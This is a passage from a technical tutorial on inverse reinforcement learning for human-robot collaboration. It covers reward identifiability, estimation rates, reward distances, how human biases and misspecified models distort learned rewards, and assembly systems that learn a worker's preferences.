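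*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an algorithm for a learner that can choose its environments freely, and the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. When the choice is restricted, the paper proposes picking each new environment to eliminate as many of the remaining rewards as possible. This principle is sensible for a factory too, although a factory can offer only a few variations.

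Demonstrations with a deadline can sometimes replace demonstrations in a second environment. Near the deadline, the person has less future reward to consider, so immediate rewards influence each choice more. Cao and colleagues show that these changes in behavior can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward does not change over time and the learner knows the reward for the final state. When outcomes are certain, it is enough that the arm can wait at its starting point and that the deadline allows at least one more step than the shortest route to the most distant state. However, the learner must know how the person acts at each amount of remaining time, which requires many more demonstrations.

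Economists often assume instead that they know the reward of one action, the anchor action, in every state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that their standard model of sequential choice is equivalent to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, so the same assumption works here. It leaves one equation and one unknown value for each state, which is enough to solve for V. Waiting, with a fixed penalty per time step, would be a poor anchor for a robot arm if the technician dislikes having it close. Waiting 20 centimetres away would then have a lower reward than waiting across the room, and the fixed penalty would hide this important preference.

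### What a short feature list adds

A linear reward with a few features cannot represent most of the alternative rewards that shaping and redistribution allow. Rolland and colleagues extend their rank test to this case and note that fewer features make the reward easier to identify.

The handover shows how features and a second environment work together. Let *c* and *d* be the weights on a catch and a drop, and let *t* be the total weight on the extra time that a slow handover takes. Suppose the technician chooses the slow handover 27 per cent of the time without gloves and 95 per cent of the time with them. The logarithms of the odds are −1 and 3, so

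0.1(c − d) + t = −1

0.5(c − d) + t = 3

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives *c* − *d* = 10, and therefore *t* = −2. A drop is as bad as five times the delay of a slow handover. The first equation alone would also fit *c* − *d* = 0 and *t* = −1, which describes someone who doesn't mind drops. The individual values of *c* and *d* remain unknown, but they don't affect the choice because every handover ends in one of the two outcomes.

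This calculation works only because a catch has the same weight after a fast handover as after a slow one. If the two cases had separate weights, two equations would not be enough to determine them all. The feature list is also an assumption, and demonstrations can determine the weights very precisely even if the list omits something the technician cares about.

### How quickly the estimates improve

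Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how fast the learned weights of a linear reward approach the best possible weights as the number of demonstrations *n* grows. Earlier guarantees for the excess risk, which measures how much worse the learned weights fit than the best ones, shrank only as 1/√n, so a tenfold improvement required a hundred times as many demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a rate of 1/n for entropy-based methods, so ten times as many are enough once *n* is large. The squared error in the weights also falls as 1/n, and no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors when outcomes are deterministic and the model is correct.

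Their bound measures an error in the weights by how much it changes the predicted behaviour. This matters in the example with routes A, B and C, where the ratio of the two weights varied less than their sizes. With 100 carries, the usual large-sample formula gives standard errors of 0.45 and 0.76 for the weights of −2.48 and −4.28, but only 0.07 for their ratio of 1.72.

More demonstrations do not reduce the error in the weights along directions where changing them has no effect on behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that these directions do not depend on the weights' values. An engineer can therefore look for them in advance by setting all the weights to zero and computing the curvature of the likelihood if the outcome of every action is certain, or of the feature-matching objective in general. In the first room, where time steps and close steps add up to six on every path, the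 curvature is zero in the direction that raises both weights by the same amount. The engineer can fix this by moving the bench or the shelf before recording any demonstrations.

When actions have uncertain outcomes, maximising the probability of the recorded actions avoids mistaking chance outcomes for the demonstrator's preferences. But Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the problem is then generally not convex, so an optimiser may stop at a poor solution. Matching feature counts remains a convex problem but may need more data. It is still not known whether any practical algorithm achieves the best possible rate in this setting.

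Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, do not require a linear reward. They first estimate the person's policy and then choose the compatible reward with the smallest average square. If the soft action values are smooth functions of a state with *d* dimensions, the squared error falls roughly as

N^(−2b/(2b + d))

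where N is the number of recorded steps and *b* measures the smoothness. With b = 2, reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data for a two-dimensional state and about 560 times as much for a seven-dimensional one. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent. This is a strong argument for a compact description of the task.

Belomestny and colleagues state that their rule selects one representative of the compatible rewards and does not remove the ambiguity. Their guarantee therefore concerns the distance to that representative, which may differ from the person's true reward no matter how much data there is.

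### Testing a learned reward

The easiest test is held-out likelihood. The engineer sets aside some demonstrations, fits the reward to the rest and calculates the probability of the held-out demonstrations under the fitted model. A much lower score than on the training data suggests overfitting, and a better score after adding a feature suggests that the original feature list was incomplete. But rewards that predict the same behaviour get identical scores, so more held-out data from the same cell can never distinguish the technician who minds drops from the one who doesn't.

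Regret measures the consequences of an error. It is the value of the best policy minus the value of the robot's policy, both under the true reward. In a simulator, an engineer can choose a true reward, generate demonstrations from it and compute the regret exactly, which also tests the planner. With a real person the true reward is unknown, so the engineer has to use ratings or counts of drops and close passes instead, which miss anything nobody thought to measure. Even zero regret in the original cell is little evidence of low regret under other conditions. A robot that is indifferent to drops makes the right choice when the colleague catches 90 per cent of fast handovers, but it could make the wrong one if the colleague caught fewer.

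A reward distance compares two rewards across all policies. Skalse and Abate developed a family of such measures called STARC, for standardised reward comparison. The calculation begins by choosing any reference policy π and replacing each reward with

E[R(s, a, s′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(s′)]

where V^π is the value of following π under that reward and the average is over the next state. This removes the effects of potential shaping and redistribution. The next step divides each result by its overall size, so that scale does not matter. Half the straight-line distance between the two results is then a number from 0 to 1.

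In the handover example, assume that the reference policy chooses fast and slow equally often and that the task ends after one choice. With gloves, the reward that penalises drops gives −4 for fast and −1 for slow. Subtracting their average leaves −1.5 and +1.5. The reward that ignores drops gives 0 for fast and −1 for slow, which become +0.5 and −0.5. After scaling, the two rewards are opposites, so the distance between them is 1. Without gloves, both rewards give 0 for fast and −1 for slow, so the distance is 0.

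A small STARC distance between two rewards guarantees that optimising one instead of the other causes little regret, relative to the range of possible values, and a large distance guarantees that some choice of policies causes a lot of regret. Subtracting the raw rewards gives neither guarantee. Doubling a reward produces a large difference without changing any decision. Reversing the sign of a very small reward reverses the ranking of policies, even though the difference is tiny.

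Real demonstrations come without a known true reward to compare against. An engineer can instead fit several rewards with different penalties or starting values, keep those that predict about equally well, and measure the distances between them under conditions the robot may meet. Large distances suggest that the data do not determine the reward. Small distances are less informative because all the fits may share the same mistake. The distances also depend on the dynamics and discount factor used to compute them, and a large distance may come from policies that no planner would choose.

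The most direct way to check transfer is to run a trial in a changed layout, preferably one where the remaining candidate rewards predict different choices. For the handover, that means putting on the gloves, and for the tray, it could mean closing the middle path and lengthening the wide one. The technician should first demonstrate the task in the new layout so that the engineer can compare the technician's choices with the model's predictions. The robot can then attempt the task with harmless parts. Success with gloves does not show how the robot will perform with a faster belt, and a short trial can miss an uncommon failure. After twenty handovers without a drop, the true drop rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

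## When people do not act as the model assumes

The ambiguity described in the previous section remains even if the behavioural model is exactly right. If the model is wrong, the fit can converge to the wrong reward, and more demonstrations then only increase confidence in it. Skalse and Abate point to evidence that human behaviour differs detectably from data generated with the standard models. Some mismatch between model and behaviour, called misspecification, is unavoidable, so in practice it matters which mismatches do serious harm.

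### A missing feature

Suppose an engineer fits the ten carries along routes A, B and C with length as the only feature. The technician's routes average 3.5 steps, whereas routes picked at random would average 3.33. The model can match the higher average only by giving length a positive weight, about +0.10, compared with −2.48 when closeness was also a feature. A robot that planned with the length-only reward would take route C because it is the longest, as if people liked long routes.

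More data makes this worse. With ten carries, the standard error of the weight is about 0.25, so an engineer would have little confidence in its sign. With a thousand carries in the same proportions, it falls to 0.025, and the wrong sign looks firmly established.

The engineer can still catch the error by comparing predicted routes with actual ones. The length-only model predicts route B on 32 per cent of carries, but the technician takes it on 60 per cent. This check fails when the missing feature always occurs together with a listed one. If a cable lies on the floor wherever the technician's colleague stands, a reward that penalises closeness to the colleague predicts every path correctly until someone moves the cable.

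*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) defines teaching risk as a measure of how poor a policy can be when it looks optimal to a learner that lacks some of the teacher's features. For example, a robot that takes routes A and C equally often matches the technician's average route length exactly but makes 1.0 close steps per carry instead of 0.8. Haug and colleagues propose that the teacher reduce the risk by giving the learner better features.

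### Biases and false beliefs

People also depart from the model in systematic ways. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. Most people choose to wait for the $110, but 30 days later some of them take $100 immediately over $110 the next day. Ordinary discounting cannot produce this reversal, because both values grow by the same factor over the 30 days, but hyperbolic discounting can. If a person values a reward *r* after *t* days at r/(1 + 0.2t), the $100 and $110 are worth 14.3 and 15.3 at the start, and 100 and 91.7 thirty days later.

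Some people foresee temptations and plan around them. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, an agent that planned this way took a longer and more dangerous path to a large reward to avoid passing a small one. A learner that assumed ordinary discounting could easily infer, wrongly, that the agent took the detour because it disliked the small reward.

False beliefs have a similar effect. In the handover example, a drop was 10 points worse than a catch, a slow handover cost 2 points, and the colleague caught 90 per cent of fast handovers. Suppose the technician wrongly believes that the colleague catches 98 per cent. The logarithm of the odds of choosing the slow handover is then

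0.02 × 10 − 2 = −1.8

instead of −1. A learner that knows the cost of delay and uses the true catch rate looks for the number *x* that satisfies 0.1x − 2 = −1.8, and gets 2. The technician's dislike of drops appears to be a fifth of its real size.

Researchers have built versions of inverse reinforcement learning that account for hyperbolic discounting, risk aversion and several other biases. Each version helps only if the person has the bias it models. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month ahead and still misses the deadline because they misjudged the work. A learner that attributed this to hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

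### Options the person never considered

A learner infers a person's preferences by comparing what the person did with what they could have done. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study what happens when the learner has the wrong list of alternatives. They imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, fuller packet. If a robot assumes that the shopper saw both, it infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

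The error comes from the partition function, which adds up the weights of all the options. Suppose the technician does not know about route C. In 100 carries, the technician takes B 85 times, A 14 times, and C once by accident. Fitting the model as if the technician knew all three routes gives weights of −6.25 for length and −8.05 for closeness. These weights make a close step only 1.3 times as bad as a time step, instead of 1.7 times. If a pallet later blocked route B, the robot would take A and pass close to the person, although the technician's real preferences favour C over A.

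Freedman and colleagues simulated errors in the robot's list of the options available to the person, using four grid worlds containing lava. The median loss was zero for every type of error, because the mistaken reward often led to the same plan as the true one. The errors cancel out on average if the person would choose the same option from either list and the robot's list is as likely to be too long as too short. The average loss was much larger when the person's list lacked the best option and each list contained options missing from the other. The person's choice can then be one of the worst on the robot's list, which leads the robot to infer nearly the opposite of the truth.

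Another test gave the simulated person a more realistic bias. The person considered only paths that ended at the goal, since people tend to think of a goal as the end of a task. The robot also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, which was better under the true reward. The person had not considered this path and demonstrated a long one through lava. The robot lost 0.666 points by using the reward it learned from this demonstration, in a world where the goal was worth 2.

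### Differences in skill

Randomness spread evenly over the task does little harm. If half the carries come from the technician and half from a new colleague who picks routes at random, the fitted weights shrink by more than half, but their ratio only falls from 1.72 to 1.66.

Uneven skill is a bigger problem. Someone who is practised in the aisle but clumsy at the bench will make almost random choices at the bench. If the model has one level of randomness for the whole task, those choices will look like indifference to everything that matters there.

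Rawat and Rust explain that economic models attribute the randomness to information that the observer cannot see, which the person uses to choose optimally. The exponential formula can therefore suit a highly skilled worker as well as a careless one. But the hidden information must be unrelated to the listed features, or it will distort the weights as the cable does.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

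Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine exactly which false assumptions are harmless when data are unlimited. Their strict standard requires the learned reward to rank all policies as the true reward does, and their looser one requires only that the two rewards have the same best policies. The table shows which errors each behavioural model tolerates.

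| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the whole ranking | Errors that preserve the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Wrong level of randomness | Any error, if the person takes the best actions most often and all others sometimes |
| Maximum causal entropy | Wrong level of randomness | Some further errors, with no simple description |
| Always optimal | None | None |

The Boltzmann-rational model's tolerance is useful because an engineer rarely knows the exact probabilities of a person's actions but can often assume that good actions are the most common. Maximum causal entropy lacks this tolerance because it can make a second-best action the most likely one if that action leaves more good options open later. The two models can therefore infer different objectives from the same action frequencies.

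None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. This is a problem because engineers usually choose the discount factor for convenience, and psychologists' estimates of how people discount vary widely. The 2023 paper left open whether a small error would distort the learned reward only slightly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that however small the error in either quantity, the distance between the true and learned rewards can reach about half of the STARC scale, which they consider very large. The cause is the potential shaping and redistribution described in the previous section.

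Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a restricted set of rewards might exclude these worst cases if it still contains the true reward. A short feature list does seem to help in the example of the three carrying routes. Suppose the technician's weights are −2.48 and −4.28, the technician discounts with γ = 0.99, and the learner assumes no discounting. The learned ratio is then 1.78 instead of 1.72, which is nearly harmless. The error is no longer harmless if the technician's discount factor is 0.9, which gives a learned ratio of 2.8. Neither error can be detected from the fit, because two weights can match any split among three routes as long as the person uses all of them.

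Another theorem in the 2024 paper concerns small errors in the observed policy, including errors from a limited sample. It shows that two rewards can produce arbitrarily close policies and still rank policies in almost opposite ways. For example, a person might go left 50.1 per cent of the time and right otherwise, so a slight miscount can reverse the inferred preference. The practical danger is smaller than the theorem may suggest, because someone so close to indifferent loses little either way, and STARC distances ignore how much is at stake.

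### Rational and anti-rational explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's biases from their reward, which limits the obvious remedy of learning both together. They describe a person by a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is the reward and *p* is a planner that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the observed policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

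Any reward at all fits together with a planner that ignores it and always produces π. To construct a more troubling pair, define a planner −p that treats each reward as *p* would treat its negative:

(−p)(R) = p(−R)

It follows that

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A rational technician who dislikes being close to people takes the wide path around them, and so does one who likes being close but always chooses the worst available option. A robot that learned the second explanation and planned well would seek people out. Demonstrations in more rooms cannot show which explanation is correct, because both predict the same action in every room.

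When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The anti-rational pair, whose planner minimizes the negated reward, needs little more than two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the rational one.

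Some absurd pairs of planner and reward are probably simpler than the true pair. One combines a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for everything else. Any pair has to reproduce the person's policy, and this one adds only a few lines of code to that policy. A realistic pair must also specify how strong each bias is in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd pairs are close to the shortest possible, given a reasonable programming language, but they only argue informally that the realistic pair is longer. The simplicity rule still fails if it counts the program's running time as well as its length.

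*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that draws on this paper, compares the situation to two physical theories that make identical predictions. No evidence can change their relative probability, and either works equally well for prediction. But the choice between R and −R matters a great deal for a robot that acts on the reward.

### How far reasonable assumptions go

Armstrong and Mindermann do not consider the problem hopeless. People judge each other's aims all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and observation. The paper calls these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as sensible behaviour.

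Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This assumption alone is not enough, since an anti-rational person could be just as consistent. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows the reward in some of the tasks.

Assuming that people act near-optimally rules out the anti-rational technician, and the assumption is very safe for carrying a tray. It lets the robot tell which way a strong preference points, but not whether a technician passes on the left out of habit or because of a slight preference. People may not be able to settle such cases either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

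Tasks with known rewards can provide more detail about a person's habits and mistakes. For example, an engineer could ask a technician to carry an empty tray across an empty room as fast as possible. Any detour would then probably be a habit or a mistake. The engineer still has to assume that the technician follows the instruction and has the same habits during ordinary work.

Another reply is that evidence about preferences can come from a person's reasoning as well as their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. She matches his bet. She may want to win the money and think Bob is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he does hold them. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning is different. Someone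 who could inspect that reasoning and work out what each part of it represents could tell what she wants.

An engineer cannot read a technician's reasoning directly but can ask about it. A technician who says "I go round because of the cable" resolves an ambiguity that a thousand demonstrations might leave open. The engineer must assume that the answer is honest and that the technician knows the real reason. Both are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, so this example does not refute their theorem, but it does show that modest assumptions can resolve much of the ambiguity in a familiar task.

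### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn how a person plans. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator on 14 by 14 grids, half of them with random noise added to their choices. In one version of the method, they trained the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards and then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. For comparison, they trained the same type of network to imitate optimal or Boltzmann-rational planning, and also tried an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour. The table gives the reward a robot would earn by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

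| Demonstrator | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes Boltzmann | Network, learns the planner | Exact planner, assumes near-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 98.1 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 97.5 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 87.5 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 8.7 |
| Hyperbolic, unaware of future temptation, noisy | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 47.7 |
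| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner gave the best average result and avoided the disastrous ones. But the network plans only approximately, so with an optimal demonstrator it did about 11 percentage points worse than the exact planner. The exact planner also did well with several biased demonstrators, partly because a robot that knows where the best square is can get nearly all the available reward by going there and staying.

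Another version of the method worked without known rewards. It started from a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted the planner and the rewards to fit the demonstrations. It averaged 85 or 86 per cent, depending on the training schedule. Without the optimal starting point, the averages fell to 2.6 and −3.9 per cent.

That failure illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. With optimal demonstrators, the version that scored 2.6 per cent learned rewards that were almost useless for planning, yet it predicted 72.4 per cent of actions on grids with new walls, compared with 63.6 per cent for the same method with the optimal start. Good predictions from a jointly learned planner and reward are therefore weak evidence that the reward is right.

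The experiments used thousands of simulated demonstrations, far more than a technician would provide. Modeling a small set of plausible biases with a few adjustable numbers is probably more practical for a workstation than learning a planner from scratch.

### When irrational behaviour helps

A bias that the learner understands can make behaviour more informative. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight biases by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time, for example by shortening the planning horizon or exaggerating the chances of good outcomes. The learner knew the exact bias. In small random tasks, seven of the eight biases had at least one strength at which the learner inferred the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person.

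A driving simulation shows why. The driver had to merge in traffic and had one of four possible rewards, each giving a different weight to speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under every reward, so the behaviour revealed almost nothing about which reward the driver had. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The table shows how much the learner found out about the reward (1.39 would be complete knowledge) and how closely the weights from Levine and Koltun's local method matched the true ones (1 means the weights were in the right proportions).

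| Steps the driver planned ahead | Information gained | Similarity of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 |

The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model of the person. Chan and colleagues found that a learner that treated biased people as merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored the demonstrations and kept its initial probabilities. In one simulation, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward because a larger one lay beyond their planning horizon. The learner inferred that the larger reward could not be worth much more than the small one.

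An approximate model was often enough to avoid this damage. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength gave much better results than assuming noisy rationality. A model of short-sightedness helped even when its mathematical form was wrong. The learner still needs a precise model of the bias to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one, and nobody has such a model for a real technician. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate, but they did not test this with people, and acting that way near a moving robot arm would be a bad idea.

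### Teaching is different from working

A person who is teaching may act differently from one who is working. To show the robot that it should keep its distance, the technician might take route C on 80 carries out of 100, B on 18 and A on 2. A learner that treated these carries as ordinary work would estimate that a close step is as bad as 4.1 time steps, when the technician's usual behaviour implies 1.7.

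*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats teaching as a game between a person and a robot. The person knows the reward weights, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible set. Both can act, and both receive the person's reward. If the robot learns that the person wants coffee, it therefore tries to get coffee for the person rather than for itself. Both players earn more reward when the robot is better informed, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn.

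The best strategies for the two players can be found by solving a planning problem with a single decision-maker and a partly hidden state. The robot needs to track only the current situation and its probabilities for the weights. The planning problem is much easier than a general game of this kind but can still be very hard.

One of the paper's examples shows why expert demonstration is not always the best way to teach. A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely and the person's true θ is 0.52.

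A person who works without trying to teach the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04 points, instead of one item of each kind, worth 1. The robot can infer only that θ, the value of a paperclip, is above 0.5, so its average estimate is 0.75. It makes 90 paperclips, expecting 67.5 points, but they are worth only 46.8 to this person. If the person had made one of each, a robot that understood the signal would have made 50 of each, worth 50 points, so the person would have gained 3.2 points from the robot's work by giving up 0.04 in the demonstration.

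With the best strategies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). Averaged over every possible θ, this raises the combined reward from 69 to about 69.3, so expert demonstration is very close to optimal here, but slightly below it.

The difference between performing a task and teaching it can be larger when there is more to learn. In a simulated navigation task, an expert went straight to the best area, and the robot learned little beyond where that area was. A teaching path, chosen by a program that took into account how the robot learned, visited several good areas and gave the robot a better estimate of the whole reward. The robot still used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and assumed that it was watching an expert, so the improvement came from the choice of path.

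People seldom have that knowledge. Osa and colleagues point out that it may be easier for a person to do a complicated task well than to teach it optimally, because optimal teaching also requires thinking about how the robot learns. One compromise is a method by Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes, described by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which the teacher picks informative starting points and an expert performs the task normally from each one. For MaxEnt IRL, the engineer can choose the layouts and ask the technician to work in them as usual. The engineer should leave deliberately exaggerated demonstrations out of the fit unless the behavioural model accounts for teaching.

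## Teaching a robot an assembly task and having it help

The arm in the tray example does the same job as the person who taught it, so it can plan directly with the reward it has learned. In assembly, the technician usually fits the parts together while the robot fetches whatever the technician needs next. The learned reward then describes how the technician likes to work, and the robot uses it to predict and prepare for the technician's next step.

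Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Facilitating Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks by Teaching-Learning-Collaboration from Human Demonstrations*, describe how a worker teaches a robot an assembly task and the robot then helps with it. The worker first tells the robot, in ordinary speech, how they prefer to do the job, and then demonstrates the assembly. MaxEnt IRL finds the assembly strategy that best fits the demonstrations, and the robot adds it to its stored knowledge of the task. When the two work together, the robot uses that knowledge to help without waiting for a command. If the product changes, the worker teaches the robot again, with no need to rewrite its program.

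The number of states is a serious obstacle to this approach. If a state has to record which part is in which place and which tool goes with it, every new colour, tool or place multiplies the number of possible states. Three of the same researchers, Chen, Wang and Jia (2024), tackled this problem with a later system, TC-IRL, in *Task Constraint-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. TC-IRL first learns the fixed rules of the task by counting, then uses inverse reinforcement learning only for the choices those rules don't determine.

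### Learning the rules of the task

In the TC-IRL experiments, a person stood opposite a two-armed robot at a shared table. There were 18 parts in three shapes and three colours, and 15 fasteners in the same three shapes. The paper treats the fasteners as tools. A part fits a fastener only if their shapes match. The person joined a part to a fastener and placed the result on a grid, where the upper half had to be red and the lower half blue, with any shape allowed. The person demonstrated this three times on a 2-by-2 grid while six cameras tracked both hands.

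To learn which tool goes with which part, the program measures the share of each demonstration that the person spent holding a given tool in one hand and a given part in the other. It averages these shares over the demonstrations and matches each part with the tool that has the highest average. The same measurements show which hand the person usually used to hold the tool.

To learn what belongs in each place, the program looks at each property of the parts separately. A colour or shape becomes a rule for a place if it appeared there in at least a fraction 1 − p of the demonstrations, where p is the assumed chance of a demonstration error. If p is 0.1, the threshold is 90 per cent, so a place that held a red part in all three demonstrations gets the rule "red". A single error would lower the share to 67 per cent, and the program would not learn the rule.

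Coincidences can also create false rules. If the person picks shapes at random, a given place has a one in nine chance of holding the same shape in all three demonstrations, and the chance of this happening in at least one of the four places is more than a third. The robot would then not bring other shapes to that place, even though the person doesn't care which shape goes there. The demonstrators in the experiment had been told how to demonstrate each kind of rule, and they varied the shapes. In a factory, someone would have to give the same advice or check the learned rules. Checking them is easy because they are short and readable.

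### Fitting the working style and planning the help

Under these rules, a state only needs to record which places are full and which one the person filled last. An action is the choice of the next place to fill. The features describe working style, such as filling the grid row by row, from left to right, or from far to near. Chen, Wang and Jia assume that the outcome of every action is certain, so the original 2008 path formula applies.

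A 2 by 2 grid shows what the fit does. There are 24 orders in which to fill it. Each order has three moves from one place to the next, and eight orders have no move that stays in the same row, eight have one and eight have two. If the only feature counts these same-row moves and its weight is θ, the row-by-row orders together have the probability

exp(2θ) / (1 + exp(θ) + exp(2θ))

This is one third when θ is 0 and 95 per cent when θ is 3. If every demonstration goes row by row, no finite θ fits best, as with a technician who never takes route A. The weight then shows that the person prefers to work in rows, but not how strongly. That is enough for TC-IRL because its planner only looks for the best next action.

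The robot can help with a larger grid without new demonstrations. It asks for the new height and width, and stretches the small grid to fit. Each place in the larger grid takes its colour and shape rules from the nearest place in the stretched one. The reward weights stay the same, since the person's style presumably doesn't depend on grid size. The program then builds a new MDP and computes the value of each state.

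In one trial on a grid with four rows of three, the person filled the right-hand and middle places of the nearest row. The robot predicted that the person would fill the left-hand place next. It picked up a blue part and a matching fastener, using whichever arm was closer to each, and delivered the part to the person's right hand and the fastener to the left. It then predicted that the person would fill the next row from right to left, and so on to the end.

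### How much the perfect score proves

Chen, Wang and Jia tested four assembly orders, each with a left-handed and a right-handed preference, on grids of 2 by 5 and 4 by 3. The robot got all 144 predicted places, 288 picks and 288 handovers right.

The paper acknowledges that these figures depend on correct calibration of the cameras, the robot and the positions of the objects. They are therefore weak evidence of how well the system would work in a workshop where a sleeve hides a marker or someone nudges the parts tray. The paper also doesn't give the number of participants.

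The people in the test were very consistent too. Once the robot has inferred that someone works row by row from right to left, it can predict the rest of the order, so the 144 predictions are closer to 16 independent tests, one for each combination of order, hand and grid. A few lines of code that continued the pattern would probably have scored just as well. Inverse reinforcement learning should be more useful when a person's preferences conflict, for example when someone likes to finish a row but also to use up all the red parts first. The experiment did not include such cases.

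The table shows how much the learned rules shrink the problem. For conventional inverse reinforcement learning, Chen, Wang and Jia calculated the sizes from a formula and list the computing time only as more than ten minutes for every grid.

| Grid | States in TC-IRL | States without the learned rules | Computing time of TC-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 28 | 1.3 × 10⁷ | less than 0.001 s |
| 2 × 4 | 1,016 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.4 s |
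| 2 × 5 | 5,110 | 7.5 × 10²⁰ | 11 s |
| 4 × 3 | 24,564 | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | 292 s |

TC-IRL's saving over a sensible hand-built model is likely to be far smaller than the table shows. The conventional model in the comparison has 1,296 actions for the 4 by 3 grid, one for every combination of 12 places, nine kinds of part, three tools, two robot arms and two human hands. Few engineers would build such a model, because they would know which fastener fits which part and would let a separate program choose the robot's arm.

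The growth in TC-IRL's number of states is also a concern. The published sizes follow n(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) for *n* places, so each extra place slightly more than doubles the number of states, and a 5 by 5 grid would have about 419 million. The 292 seconds could probably be reduced a lot, though. The program generates a table of 7.2 billion entries, one for every combination of state, action and next state. Each action in a given state leads to only one next state, so a list of fewer than 300,000 entries would hold the same information.

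### Carrying a preference over to a different product

In *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021) asked whether weights learned on one product could predict how the same person would assemble a different kind of product. Each participant did a six-step practice assembly, which took under four minutes on average, and then built a model airplane in 17 steps. The researchers used MaxEnt IRL to fit six weights to the practice assembly alone.

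The features had to make sense for both products, so they refer to the person's effort instead of to particular parts. Two of them record whether an action uses the same part or the same tool as the one before. The other four record whether the person does physically or mentally demanding actions early or late. If an action has an effort rating ε and the person does it when a fraction ψ of the task is complete, it adds

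ψε to the "late" feature and (1 − ψ)ε to the "early" feature

Screwing in a long bolt with a rating of 5, four fifths of the way through the task, adds 4 to one and 1 to the other. Because the two amounts always add up to the rating and everyone has to complete every action, raising both weights by the same amount changes nothing, just as with time steps and close steps in the first tray example. This does no harm here because the same is true of the airplane, but the four effort weights express only two preferences.

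The practice task included actions with every combination of high and low physical and mental effort, so that the order people chose would show which they put off. Nemlekar and colleagues conclude that the learned weights could be used to anticipate people's steps on the airplane accurately, without any demonstration of that task. This is a more demanding use of the reward than TC-IRL's, and a better argument for learning one. A preference for leaving hard work until last can help predict when someone will work on the propeller, which a recorded sequence of six steps with bolts and wires cannot do.

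### Recognising what type of worker a newcomer is

A worker who has just joined the line may not have given the robot any demonstrations. Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2015) addressed this problem in *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* by assuming that most people follow one of a few common strategies. A robot that has learned a reward for each strategy only has to work out which one the new worker follows.

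Fifteen people gave demonstrations, each a sequence of alternating human and robot actions. The person chose the robot's actions as well as their own. A clustering program then sorted the sequences into types, so that people who work in opposite ways were not averaged together. Each type had a table giving the probability of each action following every other action, which the program first filled with random values. The program then assigned each sequence to the type whose table made it most probable, recalculated each table from the sequences assigned to its type, and repeated both steps until the assignments stopped changing.

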